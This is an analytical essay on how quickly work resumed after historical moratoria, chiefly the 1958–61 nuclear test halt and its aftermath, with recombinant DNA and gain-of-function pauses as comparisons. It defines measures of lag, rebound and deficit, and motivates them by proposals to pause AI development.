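# How fast activity resumed after historical technology moratoria

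## What it means for work to come back after a halt

A moratorium is an agreed or ordered halt to an activity, and is meant to be temporary. Nuclear weapons testing, recombinant DNA research and gain-of-function research on viruses each went through one. People who thought the work dangerous stopped some or all of it, and it later resumed in all three fields.

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union halted nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 without a treaty. President Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban if the Soviet Union did not test either. The United States stopped testing on 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union ended the halt on 1 September 1961 by starting a new series of tests, and the United States resumed testing two weeks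 later.

Recombinant DNA joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, and researchers usually copy the result inside bacteria. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al.) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and those that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself. The request had no legal force. In February 1975, scientists at the Asilomar Conference in California agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for the laboratories it ran or funded.

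Gain-of-function research here means experiments likely to make a virus more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new money for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. This was a funding pause, which withholds money but leaves research with other funders legal. Officials could only encourage other researchers, including those who already held federal grants, to stop voluntarily. The pause ended on 19 December 2017.

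How these halts ended matters now because some people propose pausing the development of artificial intelligence. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, starts with a hypothetical worldwide ban that stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifts completely. If developers resumed where they had left off and continued at the old pace, the ban would delay progress by five years. If they soon returned to the trend they would have followed without the ban, the lasting delay would be much shorter, and several years of advances might arrive in one jump. Writers on AI discuss this worry under the name "overhang". How far developers catch up depends largely on what keeps growing during the pause. In the mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab can catch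 up after a pause because its available computing power has kept increasing.

The historical cases can show how soon work resumed after a halt, and whether it was then faster or larger in scale than before. These need separate measures, since a field can restart within a week and never recover its old volume.

### Four measures

The *resumption lag* is the time from the end of a halt to the first restarted activity:

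$$L = t_{\text{first}} - t_{\text{end}}$$

A short lag is evidence that someone kept staff, equipment and sites ready, but it doesn't show how much work resumed. When one party ends a halt by restarting, as the Soviet Union did, its lag is zero by definition, so only the other parties' lags are worth measuring.

The *rebound ratio* is the yearly rate of activity after the halt divided by the yearly rate before it:

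$$R = \frac{\text{rate after}}{\text{rate before}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the old pace has returned. The ratio is meaningless without the years used to calculate each rate, as the example below shows.

The *deficit* is the activity that would have taken place without the halt, minus the activity that did take place, summed from the year the halt began ($t_0$) to some later year ($T$):

$$D(T) = \sum_{t=t_0}^{T} (E_t - A_t)$$

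Here $A_t$ is a count from the record, while $E_t$, the expected activity, must be estimated because no record contains it. Most disputes about a deficit are over how to estimate $E_t$.

*Catch-up* is activity above the old rate that shrinks the deficit. In any one year it amounts to

$$C_t = A_t - E_t \quad \text{whenever } A_t > E_t$$

and full catch-up is the point at which $D(T) = 0$.

If work would have continued at a constant rate of $b$ per year without the halt, a complete stop of $H$ years leaves a deficit of $bH$. Work that resumes at $R$ times the old rate reduces this deficit by $(R-1)b$ each year, so the field catches up fully after $H/(R-1)$ years. If $R$ is 1 or below, it never catches up.

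### A field that stops for three years

A hypothetical field does 10 experiments a year, stops for three years, and restarts on the day the halt ends. Its resumption lag is zero, regardless of how much work follows. Its deficit on that day is 30 experiments, and how the deficit changes after that depends on how many experiments the field does each year.

| Experiments a year after the halt | Rebound ratio | Deficit at restart | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
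|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| 10 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

In the middle row, the field returns to 10 experiments a year and looks fully recovered, but it never makes up the 30 experiments it missed. It reaches its hundredth experiment, and every later one, three years after it otherwise would have. At 20 experiments a year, the delay shrinks by one year annually and disappears after three years. Even then, the halt has a temporary effect, because for six years from its start the running total is lower than it would have been.

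Now suppose that researchers spent the halt preparing a backlog of experiments, ran 20 in the first year after it and then fell back to 10 a year. The rebound ratio is 2 over one year but 1.33 over three, and the deficit stays at 20. Quoting only the first-year ratio would therefore make the halt look more futile than the three-year ratio does.

Halts are often partial. If a halt stops only a share $s$ of the work, the deficit is $sbH$ and the time to clear it is $sH/(R-1)$. Hospitals had something like a partial halt during the COVID-19 pandemic. *What happened to the most frequent surgeries*, an analysis of operations in Brazil's public health system, cites an estimate that a 20% increase in surgical capacity would clear a three-month backlog in 11 months. The formula gives 15 months for a total stop of three months. The shorter figure would fit a shutdown that halted about three-quarters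 of operations, though the estimate's other assumptions may also differ. Brazil recovered more slowly, as operations increased from 2021 but not by enough to make up for the backlog of 2020 and 2021, which included an estimated 62,864 hernia repairs.

### What distorts the measures

People who expect a halt may rush to finish work before it starts. If the invented field had rushed to run 20 experiments in its last year, and we used only that year as the baseline, a return to 10 experiments a year would look like a slump (a ratio of 0.5) and a return to 20 would look merely normal (a ratio of 1). The apparent deficit at restart would also double, from 30 to 60.

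Nuclear testing sped up before the halt. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) complained that the Soviet Union had tested intensively from late September to the end of October. The United States hurried too, with 32 tests in 1957 and 77 in 1958, according to the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group. Using an average over several earlier years as the baseline reduces the effect of the rush, but some of the hurried work was probably brought forward from later. If the 10 extra experiments in the invented field were planned for the following year, the halt cost 20 experiments, not 30. A deficit counted from the start of the halt misses this, so a rush has to be counted separately.

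Growth causes a different error. A flat baseline takes the average of past years as the expected rate, which is reasonable for a steady field and wrong for an expanding one. Suppose the invented field had done 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 experiments in its last five years. The average is still 10, and on a flat baseline a return at 20 a year clears the deficit in three years, as before. But the field was adding 2 experiments every year. A trend baseline extends that line:

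$$E_t = \alpha + \beta t$$

with $\beta$, the yearly increase, equal to 2. The expected activity during the halt becomes 16, 18 and 20, a deficit of 54. In the three years after it the field would have done 22, 24 and 26 experiments, so at 20 a year it falls further behind and the deficit reaches 66. The same events count as full catch-up on one baseline and as no catch-up on the other.

Demographers met this problem when they estimated how many people the pandemic had killed, because excess deaths (actual minus expected), like a deficit in activity, depend on the expected level. *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* fitted a line to each country's deaths from 2015 to 2019. Monthly deaths in Russia had been falling by about 2,300 each year. The midpoint of those five years is three years before 2020, so a flat average overshot the expected monthly figure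 for 2020 by about 7,000. In the United States, where deaths were rising, a flat average was too low. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on Ukrainian mortality, 2020–2021* gives the same warning about the "average method". A growing research field is like the American case, in that a flat baseline sets expectations too low and makes recovery look better than it was.

*Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic* points out that the choice of earlier years used for a trend line can shift the expected level, and that many studies chose theirs arbitrarily. Demographers have long records to choose from, but recombinant DNA research had almost none. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the first cloning experiment dates from the summer of 1973, only a year before the pause, so any growth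 rate drawn from that period is close to a guess. Trends also do not last forever. AI Impacts extended the fall in the cost of building American nuclear power stations between 1963 and 1966 to the present day, and arrived at reactors far cheaper than even the advocates of nuclear power think deregulation could deliver. For a young field, it is safest to compute the deficit on both baselines and check whether the conclusion changes.

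Even with a good baseline, a count of tests, projects or papers measures activity rather than capability. Capability is what the technology can do, and it can advance while the count is zero. The United States held no nuclear tests in 1959, but its weapons designers worked all year. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said that the country would continue its "active program of weapon research, development and laboratory-type experimentation" while its tests remained suspended.

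A burst of activity may also add less capability than its size suggests. In his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union had carried out more than 40 tests in two months, but that these had not in themselves given it superiority in nuclear power. Some were proof tests of existing weapons, and much of the value of the rest lay in data that Soviet laboratories would need two or three years to exploit. Kennedy was explaining why the United States had to test in the atmosphere again, so he had reason to make the Soviet gains sound large, which makes his concession more believable. His claim that American scientists had got everything they could out of the data from 1958 deserves more caution because it served his case, but it is plausible that design work without experiments eventually stops producing results.

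A deficit of 30 experiments may mean a large loss of capability or hardly any. Three years of thought might let researchers learn from 10 well-chosen experiments what they would once have learned from 30, but the loss could still be large if the one experiment that mattered is among those nobody ran.

### Halts that end and halts that turn into rules

The formulas apply only to halts that end. The nuclear moratorium ended clearly in September 1961. From then on, only their own policies restrained the three powers from testing, until they signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

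After the biological halts, work resumed under rules. NIH (1976) described its recombinant DNA guidelines as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, and the guidelines still prohibited certain experiments. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause on the same day that the US health department introduced the P3CO review. Under that review, the department examines proposals likely to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before NIH decides whether to fund them.

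AI Impacts regards it as normal for temporary halts to last longer than planned. Officials find a rule easier to enact than to repeal, and the coalition that won a temporary ban is usually still there when the ban comes up for renewal. AI Impacts overstates the scope of the 1974 recombinant DNA pause, describing it as covering all such experiments when Berg and colleagues asked for the deferral of only two types. Its general claim is better supported, as temporary halts do tend to overrun. Eisenhower offered to halt nuclear tests for one year, and the halt lasted 34 months. The U.S. Government expected its funding pause to last less than a year, but it lasted 38 months.

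When rules replace a halt, the date the halt ended depends on which event is chosen to mark it. The recombinant DNA pause ended in February 1975 if the marker is the Asilomar agreement, or in June 1976 if it is the guidelines. An experiment that began in the spring of 1975 started a few weeks after the first date and more than a year before the second.

The rebound ratio also gets harder to interpret. A low ratio might mean that scientists had left the field or lost interest, or that they were waiting for approval or for a laboratory with the right containment. The rules may also change during the period being measured. Fredrickson, the NIH director who had issued the guidelines, records in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that a January 1979 revision exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others and provided for the rules to be dropped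 entirely once they were no longer needed. Recombinant DNA work was therefore under quite different restraints in 1977 and 1980, and a rise in activity between those years would reflect the looser rules as well as any recovery from the pause.

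## What the 1958–1961 nuclear test moratorium stopped and what continued

The three governments each announced different terms for the nuclear moratorium. The Soviet Union went first, declaring a unilateral halt on 31 March 1958, just after it finished a large series of tests, and calling on the United States and the United Kingdom to join. The United States went ahead with a series it was about to start in the Pacific, but agreed to technical talks on whether outsiders could detect a secret test. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

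The experts finished on 21 August, and Eisenhower offered his one-year halt the next day. The United States might renew it after the year if the powers set up an inspection system and made progress on other arms control. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, agreed to treaty talks starting on 31 October but not to a moratorium. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) traces the promises that followed. Ogle was a Los Alamos physicist who had helped run American tests since 1945.

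| Date | Government | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 1958 | United States | No tests for a year from 31 October, if the Soviet Union also stops |
| 26 August 1959 | United States | Extension to 31 December 1959 |
| 27 August 1959 | United Kingdom | No tests while the talks show prospects of success |
| 28 August 1959 | Soviet Union | No tests unless the Western powers test first |
| 29 December 1959 | United States | Free to test from 1 January 1960, but only after announcing it |
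| 30 December 1959 | Soviet Union | No tests unless the West tests first |

The United States' formal commitment to halt nuclear testing expired on 31 December 1959, but it voluntarily refrained from testing for another 20 months. The Soviet Union's promise not to resume testing unless the Western powers did remained in effect.

France had not joined the moratorium. It announced in July 1959 that it would test in the Sahara, and it exploded its first device in February 1960. The Soviet Union had promised not to test as long as "the West" did not, so on a strict reading its promise lapsed with the French test. It nevertheless did not resume testing for another 18 months.

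The moratorium held even though nobody inspected compliance. The negotiators in Geneva never agreed on who would staff the control posts or who could order a visit to the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviets wanted a veto over such visits, and Khrushchev called the inspection system "a military espionage plan". The Americans reopened the technical findings because data from their last underground tests suggested that the network would miss explosions of up to nearly 20 kilotons. In January 1959, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation also theorized that a bomb in a large enough cavity would produce only 1/300 of the expected seismic signal. Burr and Montford note that the Americans' pessimism about telling explosions from earthquakes later proved mistaken, but at the time it helped prevent an agreement.

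### The rush to test before the deadline

Eisenhower's offer gave weapons designers ten weeks' warning, which they used to fit in more tests before the moratorium. *Battlefield of the Cold War* (Fehner and Gosling, 2006) describes how the list of tests planned for Nevada that autumn kept growing. On 28 August John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built and tested American weapons, asked Eisenhower to approve 16 tests. McCone requested changes five more times, and Eisenhower approved the last of them on 29 October. By then the testers had nearly finished a series of 37. About half were safety tests, which checked that an accident with a weapon's chemical explosive would not set off a nuclear explosion.

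The testers fired four shots on 22 October, three on the 26th, three on the 29th and four on the 30th. They ran short of places to put the devices, so they set some off in small buildings under heaps of earth. One more bomb, Adam, hung from a balloon throughout 31 October. The crew was waiting for better weather because the blast might otherwise have damaged Las Vegas, and they cancelled the shot at midnight.

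The Soviet Union had resumed testing on 20 September and continued past the deadline, with tests on 1 and 3 November. General Alfred Starbird, the AEC's head of military applications, had already asked the two American weapons laboratories which tests they could carry out fastest if Soviet testing continued. McCone was reluctant to ask the President for more tests unless the Soviet Union tested again, which it did not.

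Many testers were glad to stop. Ogle calls the testing system "tired, tired, tired" and adds that it had plenty of data left to analyse. The rush to test beforehand had created this backlog, so for the first months the moratorium set the laboratories back less than one might expect from the lack of tests.

### How the United States lost its readiness in the Pacific

In 1958 the United States had two nuclear test sites, one in Nevada for smaller explosions and the Eniwetok Proving Ground, on an atoll in the Marshall Islands, for large ones. Readiness at the two sites diverged during the moratorium.

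In January 1959 planners estimated that Eniwetok could respond within three months of an order to test. In August the Defense Department and the AEC put the site on standby and gave it twelve months to respond. Crews stored equipment or took it home, and the military force on the atoll fell from 1,000 at the start of the year to about 20 by mid-December. In July 1960 the AEC handed Eniwetok over to the Pacific Missile Range, which was to keep it only in caretaker condition as a nuclear test site. Ogle concluded that an active proving ground had become "an almost useless piece of real estate".

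Joint Task Force 7, the organisation that ran the Pacific tests, also declined during the moratorium. It brought together the Army, Navy, Air Force, AEC and laboratories under a military commander. Its scientific branch, Task Group 7.1, included about 60 military staff who spent the time between test series asking every experimenter what he was trying to measure and what he needed. They turned the answers into requests for ships, aircraft and buildings, and then ran the supply system in the field. The task group closed on 31 August 1959. Ogle thinks this was possibly the most damaging single decision of the moratorium for atmospheric testing, because the task force no longer had a channel for learning what the laboratories wanted. By June 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were recommending that the task force shrink to a planning group of ten, and the task force did not outlast the moratorium.

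Officials had several reasons for these decisions. Eisenhower wanted a smaller federal budget. The State Department disliked testing on Eniwetok, which was part of a United Nations trust territory whose inhabitants had asked the UN to stop the tests. The main reason was that by April 1959 the AEC, the Defense Department, the State Department and the White House all expected any future tests to take place underground or in outer space. They thought public fear of fallout would lead to at least a ban on atmospheric tests. Three senior officers who reviewed the task force that spring thought atmospheric tests at Eniwetok were so unlikely that the site needed only enough money to prevent serious decay.

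The forecast was wrong about 1961 and 1962, when both countries tested in the atmosphere again. Ogle regretted nearly all of these cuts, and he believes the United States would have used Eniwetok if it had maintained the atoll. But he doubts that tests there would have begun sooner or taught the designers more than those it eventually carried out from Christmas Island. The shortage of people who could plan an operation may have mattered more than the loss of the site.

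### Ninety days in Nevada

The AEC wanted to be able to resume full-scale tests in Nevada within 90 days. The tests would be underground, so readiness depended mostly on having tunnels or shafts for the bombs. The Livermore laboratory in California preferred horizontal tunnels and already had several. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, wanted four vertical shafts, at first 1,100 feet deep and later 1,200. In June 1959 planners thought that if Washington approved the construction promptly, both laboratories could be ready by 1 November and could then each fire about one shot a month.

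Washington did not approve the shafts, which would have cost about $1.9 million. The AEC's field office in Albuquerque argued that contractors could drill them within three months of an order to test. At the end of September, Los Alamos took most of its equipment home. Early in 1960, Starbird found $3.3 million for Livermore's tunnels and $700,000 for Los Alamos, enough to deepen two existing holes and start two new ones. He told the field office that the money did not mean a test series was coming and that he wanted no publicity about it.

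Accounts differ on how much of the US capacity to test survived the moratorium. In the foreword to Ogle's history, the weapons scientist John Foster writes that the United States dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in both Nevada and the Pacific. Fehner and Gosling conclude that the Nevada site stayed ready enough to resume testing successfully. Ogle's own chapter fits their account of Nevada better than Foster's. He describes the Nevada site in 1960 as in "moderate health", but says the Pacific organisation continued to go downhill.

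The Nevada test site kept operating partly because it had other work. Tunnel crews stayed employed digging for underground explosions that the AEC was preparing for research on detecting secret tests. Engineers ran reactors for a nuclear rocket, starting in July 1959, and later for a nuclear-powered missile. Livermore also planned Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as blasting out a harbour in Alaska. Those explosions had to wait because no one could easily distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. Meanwhile, scientists practised making craters with chemical explosives.

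### What weapons scientists did without tests

The directors of the two laboratories disagreed about how important it was to stay ready to test. At Livermore, Edward Teller was determined to be able to test again under any circumstances. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos thought a ban might benefit the United States and saw little value in an instant response. "It takes four years to get from test to stockpile," he said. "What do a few months matter?" In June 1959 he put the chance of any return to testing at about 50%. In March 1960 he proposed to plan as though there would be no tests that year and to change direction quickly if that proved wrong. He accepted that Los Alamos would then resume testing later than it could have, but he expected a more sensible programme in the meantime.

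Skills at Los Alamos survived unevenly. The radiochemists, who worked out the yield of an explosion from its debris, still had samples to analyse and could practise on the rocket reactors. The group that studied fireballs used the time to improve its theories. But in the group that measured how fast a nuclear reaction grew inside a bomb, some members went to work on reactors and the senior ones became advisers. Ogle writes that the laboratory's ability to make that measurement was in serious jeopardy for some time. Another group had specialised in making detailed measurements inside thermonuclear devices, but theorists could not yet use those measurements, and the group's morale was very poor by the end of the moratorium.

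Air Force crews who flew through radioactive clouds to collect samples kept their skills because the reactor tests also released radioactive material for them to sample. Ogle's examples suggest that people generally kept a skill if other work required it, but lost it if their only task was to be ready.

Designers also found a way to continue very small nuclear experiments. After studying the safety tests of 1958, they concluded that four types of weapon might not be "one-point safe", meaning that a nuclear explosion could follow if the chemical explosive went off at a single point, as it might in an accident. The military stopped production in several cases and restricted how crews handled the weapons. Los Alamos proposed hydronuclear experiments, which used a weapon's explosive arrangement but far less fissile material. Eisenhower decided that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon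 test", and the laboratory began a series of 35 early in 1960. Most released less nuclear energy than a thousandth of a pound of high explosive, and the largest as much as four-tenths of a pound. Livermore did similar work in Nevada.

The experiments were far too small to replace ordinary tests. But with no agreed definition and no inspectors, each government decided for itself what the halt covered.

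US weapons capability advanced during the moratorium, but only up to a point. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC under Kennedy, described the limits in a letter to the President of 29 November 1961, published in the Office of the Historian's collection of US diplomatic documents, *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. He thought the data from 1958 were nearly used up, and Kennedy said much the same a few months later. Seaborg also wrote that the new weapons the laboratories had introduced during the halt went as far beyond tested designs as was prudent. He was arguing for atmospheric tests, and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote sceptical notes in the margin, but Seaborg was still acknowledging that the United States had introduced new weapons without testing them.

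### What the Soviet Union prepared, and when

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. In a March 1962 address, President Kennedy said the Soviets had been secretly preparing "for many months" while the Americans and British negotiated in good faith.

At a meeting on 22 November 1961, Seaborg asked Herbert Scoville of the CIA how long the Soviet Union had been getting ready to resume testing. Scoville answered that it had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring of 1961, and that the heavy build-up in the north had probably not begun until July. He said that design work had obviously gone on vigorously since 1958. He seems to have inferred this from the number and quality of the devices that the Soviet Union had just exploded, and his dates for the logistics and the build-up are also estimates.

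If Scoville was right, Kennedy's charge holds for 1961. The Geneva conference was still meeting, and the United States and Britain had a draft treaty ready on 18 April, at about the time Soviet officials were starting to organise the tests. There is much less evidence for the harsher charge that the Soviet leadership planned from 1958 to break the halt. Starbird had warned on the day the moratorium began that the Soviet Union would probably drag out negotiations to stop the United States from testing, but by Scoville's estimate nearly two and a half years passed before it began to prepare the logistics. Burr and Montford describe Khrushchev as under pressure from his own military in 1961, with a crisis growing over West Berlin. That would fit a decision made that year but doesn't prove it.

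Designing weapons did not break any promise either. American designers were also doing it, as Eisenhower had said publicly. The United States had also prepared quietly. Early in 1959, when planners looked into tests on the open sea, Starbird told them to keep their work out of public view in case people took it for a move towards testing. Ogle doubts that this would have been a misinterpretation. In June 1961, Kennedy allowed preliminary planning for new tests.

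The Soviet Union prepared for a test series it was about to carry out, while the United States prepared for one that might never happen. Soviet designers also had a large backlog when the halt ended. Scoville thought they had tested everything they had and would need at least six to nine months before testing anything else.

### Whether scientists can wait

In his March address, Kennedy rejected another uninspected moratorium in which the United States would stay constantly ready to test in case the Soviet Union broke it, a policy he expected some people to urge. He said a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never happen and had no known date, or hold large laboratories on alert while waiting for another country to break an agreement. His government had studied the idea and found it "impossible of execution".

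Soviet weapons laboratories kept designing for almost three years without a test, then supplied dozens of devices in about two months. If Scoville's dates are right, the Soviet Union did this without the constant readiness that Kennedy called impossible, leaving the heavy work at the test site until a few weeks or months before the first explosion. It could wait because it was going to choose the date. Only a country that intends to respond to someone else's breach has to be ready at all times. Kennedy could also discount the Soviet example because he had been speaking of free societies, and Soviet scientists had less say in what they worked on.

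American experience partly supports Kennedy. Several groups at Los Alamos lost people and morale while they waited. But the decline in the Pacific came mostly from budgets and a mistaken forecast, not from scientists refusing to stand by. Nevada had other useful work to do and could still test within two weeks of the Soviet resumption, so Kennedy's word "impossible" was too strong for a site like that.

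In November 1961, officials debated whether the United States could prepare for nuclear tests while a treaty banned them. When Seaborg worried that the Soviet Union could prepare another series under a treaty, one participant suggested that the United States do the same. Seaborg thought this unfeasible, and Bundy agreed that it would be hard to prepare for something the country had promised not to do. Nevertheless, one of the safeguards that the United States adopted with the 1963 treaty required it to stay ready to test in the environments where the treaty banned testing. The AEC commissioned Ogle's history to help the people who might have to resume those tests. In 1985, after more than two decades of regular underground tests, Foster judged that those tests sustained only a small fraction of what the country would need to resume atmospheric testing.

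## The return to nuclear testing after September 1961

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium by resuming testing on 1 September 1961, so its resumption lag is zero. The United States conducted its first underground test in Nevada 14 days later, on 15 September, but did not test in the Pacific until April 1962, more than seven months after the moratorium ended. Britain also resumed testing in 1962, with two tests that the Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2000) lists as joint operations with the United States.

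### Two weeks to the first shot in Nevada

The AEC knew before the halt ended that it could not test both soon and well. Ogle quotes a 17 August paper by General Betts, Starbird's successor as head of the AEC's military applications. Betts thought the Nevada site could support perhaps four tests with a reasonable chance of useful measurements. The special cable that carried signals from a bomb to the instruments was scarce. Suppliers promised more in one to three months, but recent orders had run one to four months late. Los Alamos also wanted deeper holes, but Betts had authorised no drilling because reporters might notice it and the Soviet Union might accuse the Americans of negotiating in bad faith.

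On 31 August Betts lifted the secrecy rules and told the laboratories to test something as soon as possible, with 14 September as the target. He said meeting the date mattered more than what the test measured. Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, answered the next day that the procedure "appears insane" to his senior staff. The Soviet Union had so far only announced tests, and he feared it would trick the United States into testing first.

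Kennedy waited a few days before committing to new tests. On 3 September he and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union tested on 4 and 5 September, and Kennedy then announced that the United States would resume testing underground. When Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, remarked that America had been ahead in the propaganda battle, Kennedy replied that he had not heard of any windows broken because of the Soviet decision.

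Los Alamos could have fired its first shot on 10 or 11 September. Kennedy chose Livermore to go first because its explosion would be easier to detect abroad, and he didn't want two tests on one day. Los Alamos had to wait until the 16th, which left Bradbury "hopping mad". The technical lag was therefore about ten days, and political choices caused the rest of the delay.

Livermore's shot, Antler, went off in a tunnel on the morning of 15 September. A safety panel had agreed to it after hearing that measurable fallout outside the site was extremely unlikely. Within minutes, radioactive debris poured out of the tunnel entrance, and Livermore lost nearly all the data from the test. Crews could decontaminate only about 100 feet of tunnel a day, and each worker reached the radiation limit after about three days. The AEC had planned seven tests in that tunnel complex, the only place in Nevada ready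 for explosions of up to 100 kilotons.

Shrew, the Los Alamos shot, went better. The laboratory fired it about 325 feet down a vertical hole filled with sand, and only some radioactive gas escaped. The instruments that recorded the growth of the nuclear reaction worked. But the pipe that collected debris for chemical analysis became so radioactive that scientists could take only small samples at first, and they could not yet give a precise yield.

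Betts reported on 20 September that Kennedy wanted to go faster. A week later the board that planned the Nevada tests replied that it could not speed up underground testing and that even the existing schedule was optimistic. Cable, drilling rigs and usable tunnels were in short supply. By 11 December the site had only 150 free beds, and one contractor alone was processing 153 new employees. The United States conducted ten tests in 1961. A later Los Alamos review concluded that underground shots could yield good data by the summer of 1962, nine months or more after the halt ended. The 14-day lag therefore measures only how soon the United States could set off a bomb, and learning much from the tests took far longer.

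### Seven months to the first shot in the Pacific

Atmospheric tests took longer to restart, partly because the United States had dismantled its Pacific organisation. The task force had formally closed on 30 June 1961, two months before the country needed it. In late September the Nevada planners estimated that aircraft could drop two bombs over the Pacific within two weeks. A short series with instruments on the ground would take up to three months to prepare, and a continuing programme would take six to nine. Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, wrote on 10 October that opening a Pacific site for a long series to develop new weapons would take at least six months and require a major operation.

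The other cause was Kennedy, who waited until 2 November to announce that he had ordered preparations for atmospheric tests, and who wanted as few as possible. Officials knew he would examine the case for each one himself. Ogle describes him as "dragging his heels all the way" while he looked for a treaty that would make the series unnecessary, and blames the resulting changes of plan for much of the testers' frustration.

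One of these changes concerned a balloon shot in Nevada. Some officials wanted to open the atmospheric series at home, so that the United States would not seem to be putting fallout only on other countries. In January 1962 Betts asked for a bomb of up to 10 kilotons, ready by 1 March. In February he asked for a larger one, because the small bomb might not meet the "nontechnical goals" of the event. John Foster, by then Livermore's director, suggested dropping a standard bomb of the right "political yield" from the stockpile. Betts ended the preparations on 6 March.

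Operation Dominic began in April 1962 and ran until November. Starbird commanded the new task force, which used Christmas Island, a British possession, in place of Eniwetok. The Department of Energy counts 24 American tests there. Rockets carried other bombs to high altitude from Johnston Island. Kennedy ordered preparations about two months into the delay in Pacific testing, and the first shot came more than five months after his order. By Seaborg's estimate, a full programme would probably not have been possible much before March even if Kennedy had hurried.

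### How many tests came back

The table gives the number of tests each year by the three powers that had observed the moratorium, using data from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. It excludes France, which never joined the moratorium.

| Year | Total | Soviet Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| 1956 | 33 | 9 | 18 | 6 |
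| 1957 | 55 | 16 | 32 | 7 |
| 1958 | 116 | 34 | 77 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 69 | 59 | 10 | 0 |
| 1962 | 177 | 79 | 96 | 2 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 56 | 9 | 45 | 2 |
| 1965 | 53 | 14 | 38 | 1 |
| 1966 | 66 | 18 | 48 | 0 |

In the four years before the halt, 1955 to 1958, the three powers carried out 228 tests. From 1959 to 1962 they carried out 246, although they did not test during the first 32 of those 48 months. From 1963 to 1966 they carried out 222.

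On these figures the halt cost no tests. The average for 1955–58 is 57 a year, so the deficit at the end of 1962 is

$$D(1962) = 4 \times 57 - 246 = -18$$

The negative sign means that testing had more than caught up. The deficit was 114 tests at the end of 1960, and the powers made it up within 16 months of the first Soviet shot. They tested at a yearly rate of about 185 during those months, a rebound ratio of 3.2. The ratio for 1963–66 is 0.97, so testing returned almost exactly to its old average after the surge.

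How fast testing resumed depends heavily on the baseline. In 1957 and 1958 alone, the three powers carried out 171 tests, or 85.5 a year. A straight line fitted to all four years rises by about 30 tests a year.

| Baseline | Expected in 1959 | Deficit, end of 1960 | End of 1962 | End of 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1955–58 | 57 | 114 | −18 | −12 |
| Average of 1957–58 | 85.5 | 171 | 96 | 216 |
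| Rising line, 1955–58 | 131.5 | 293 | 459 | 1,418 |

Measured against the two-year average, the surge removes less than half of the deficit, and the powers then fall further behind. The rising line leaves a huge deficit, but it also projects 340 tests in 1966, nearly one a day. Most of its steepness comes from 1958, when testers were hurrying to beat the deadline. Extending the line from 1955–57 instead still leaves a deficit of about 135 tests by the end of 1962, even after counting the extra tests of 1958 as work done early.

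The four-year average seems the fairest of these baselines. It includes the rush without letting one year set the trend, and it is close to the rate at which the powers settled from 1963. That later rate is imperfect evidence, because a treaty by then limited where they could test. But growth from 18 tests to 77 in two years was unlikely to continue. The United States had no legal limit on the number of its underground tests after 1963, and it still didn't return to anything near 77 a year.

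The combined total fully caught up in 1962 only because the Soviet surplus exceeded the American and British shortfalls. By the end of that year, the Soviet Union had conducted 73 more tests since the halt began than it would have at its 1955–58 average rate. By the same measure, the United States was 39 tests short and Britain 16 short. The United States gradually reduced its shortfall to six tests by the end of 1966. Britain, which had tested 18 times in the four years before the halt, tested five times in the eight years after it began.

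### What the counts miss

Western accounts from the time give fewer Soviet tests for 1961. In his foreword to Ogle's history, Foster counts 45 shots in 65 days from 1 September, and Kennedy told Americans there had been more than 40. The Arms Control Association lists 59 for the year, based on tests that governments or international bodies have announced or reported. Western governments could count only the tests their instruments detected, and missed small explosions most likely explain the gap. Seaborg expected that private seismic stations in the United States would probably not detect even the US test Shrew. Some of the missing tests may also have fallen outside the 65 days. If the true number were 45, the three-power total for 1959–62 would be 232, still just above the 228 of the previous four years.

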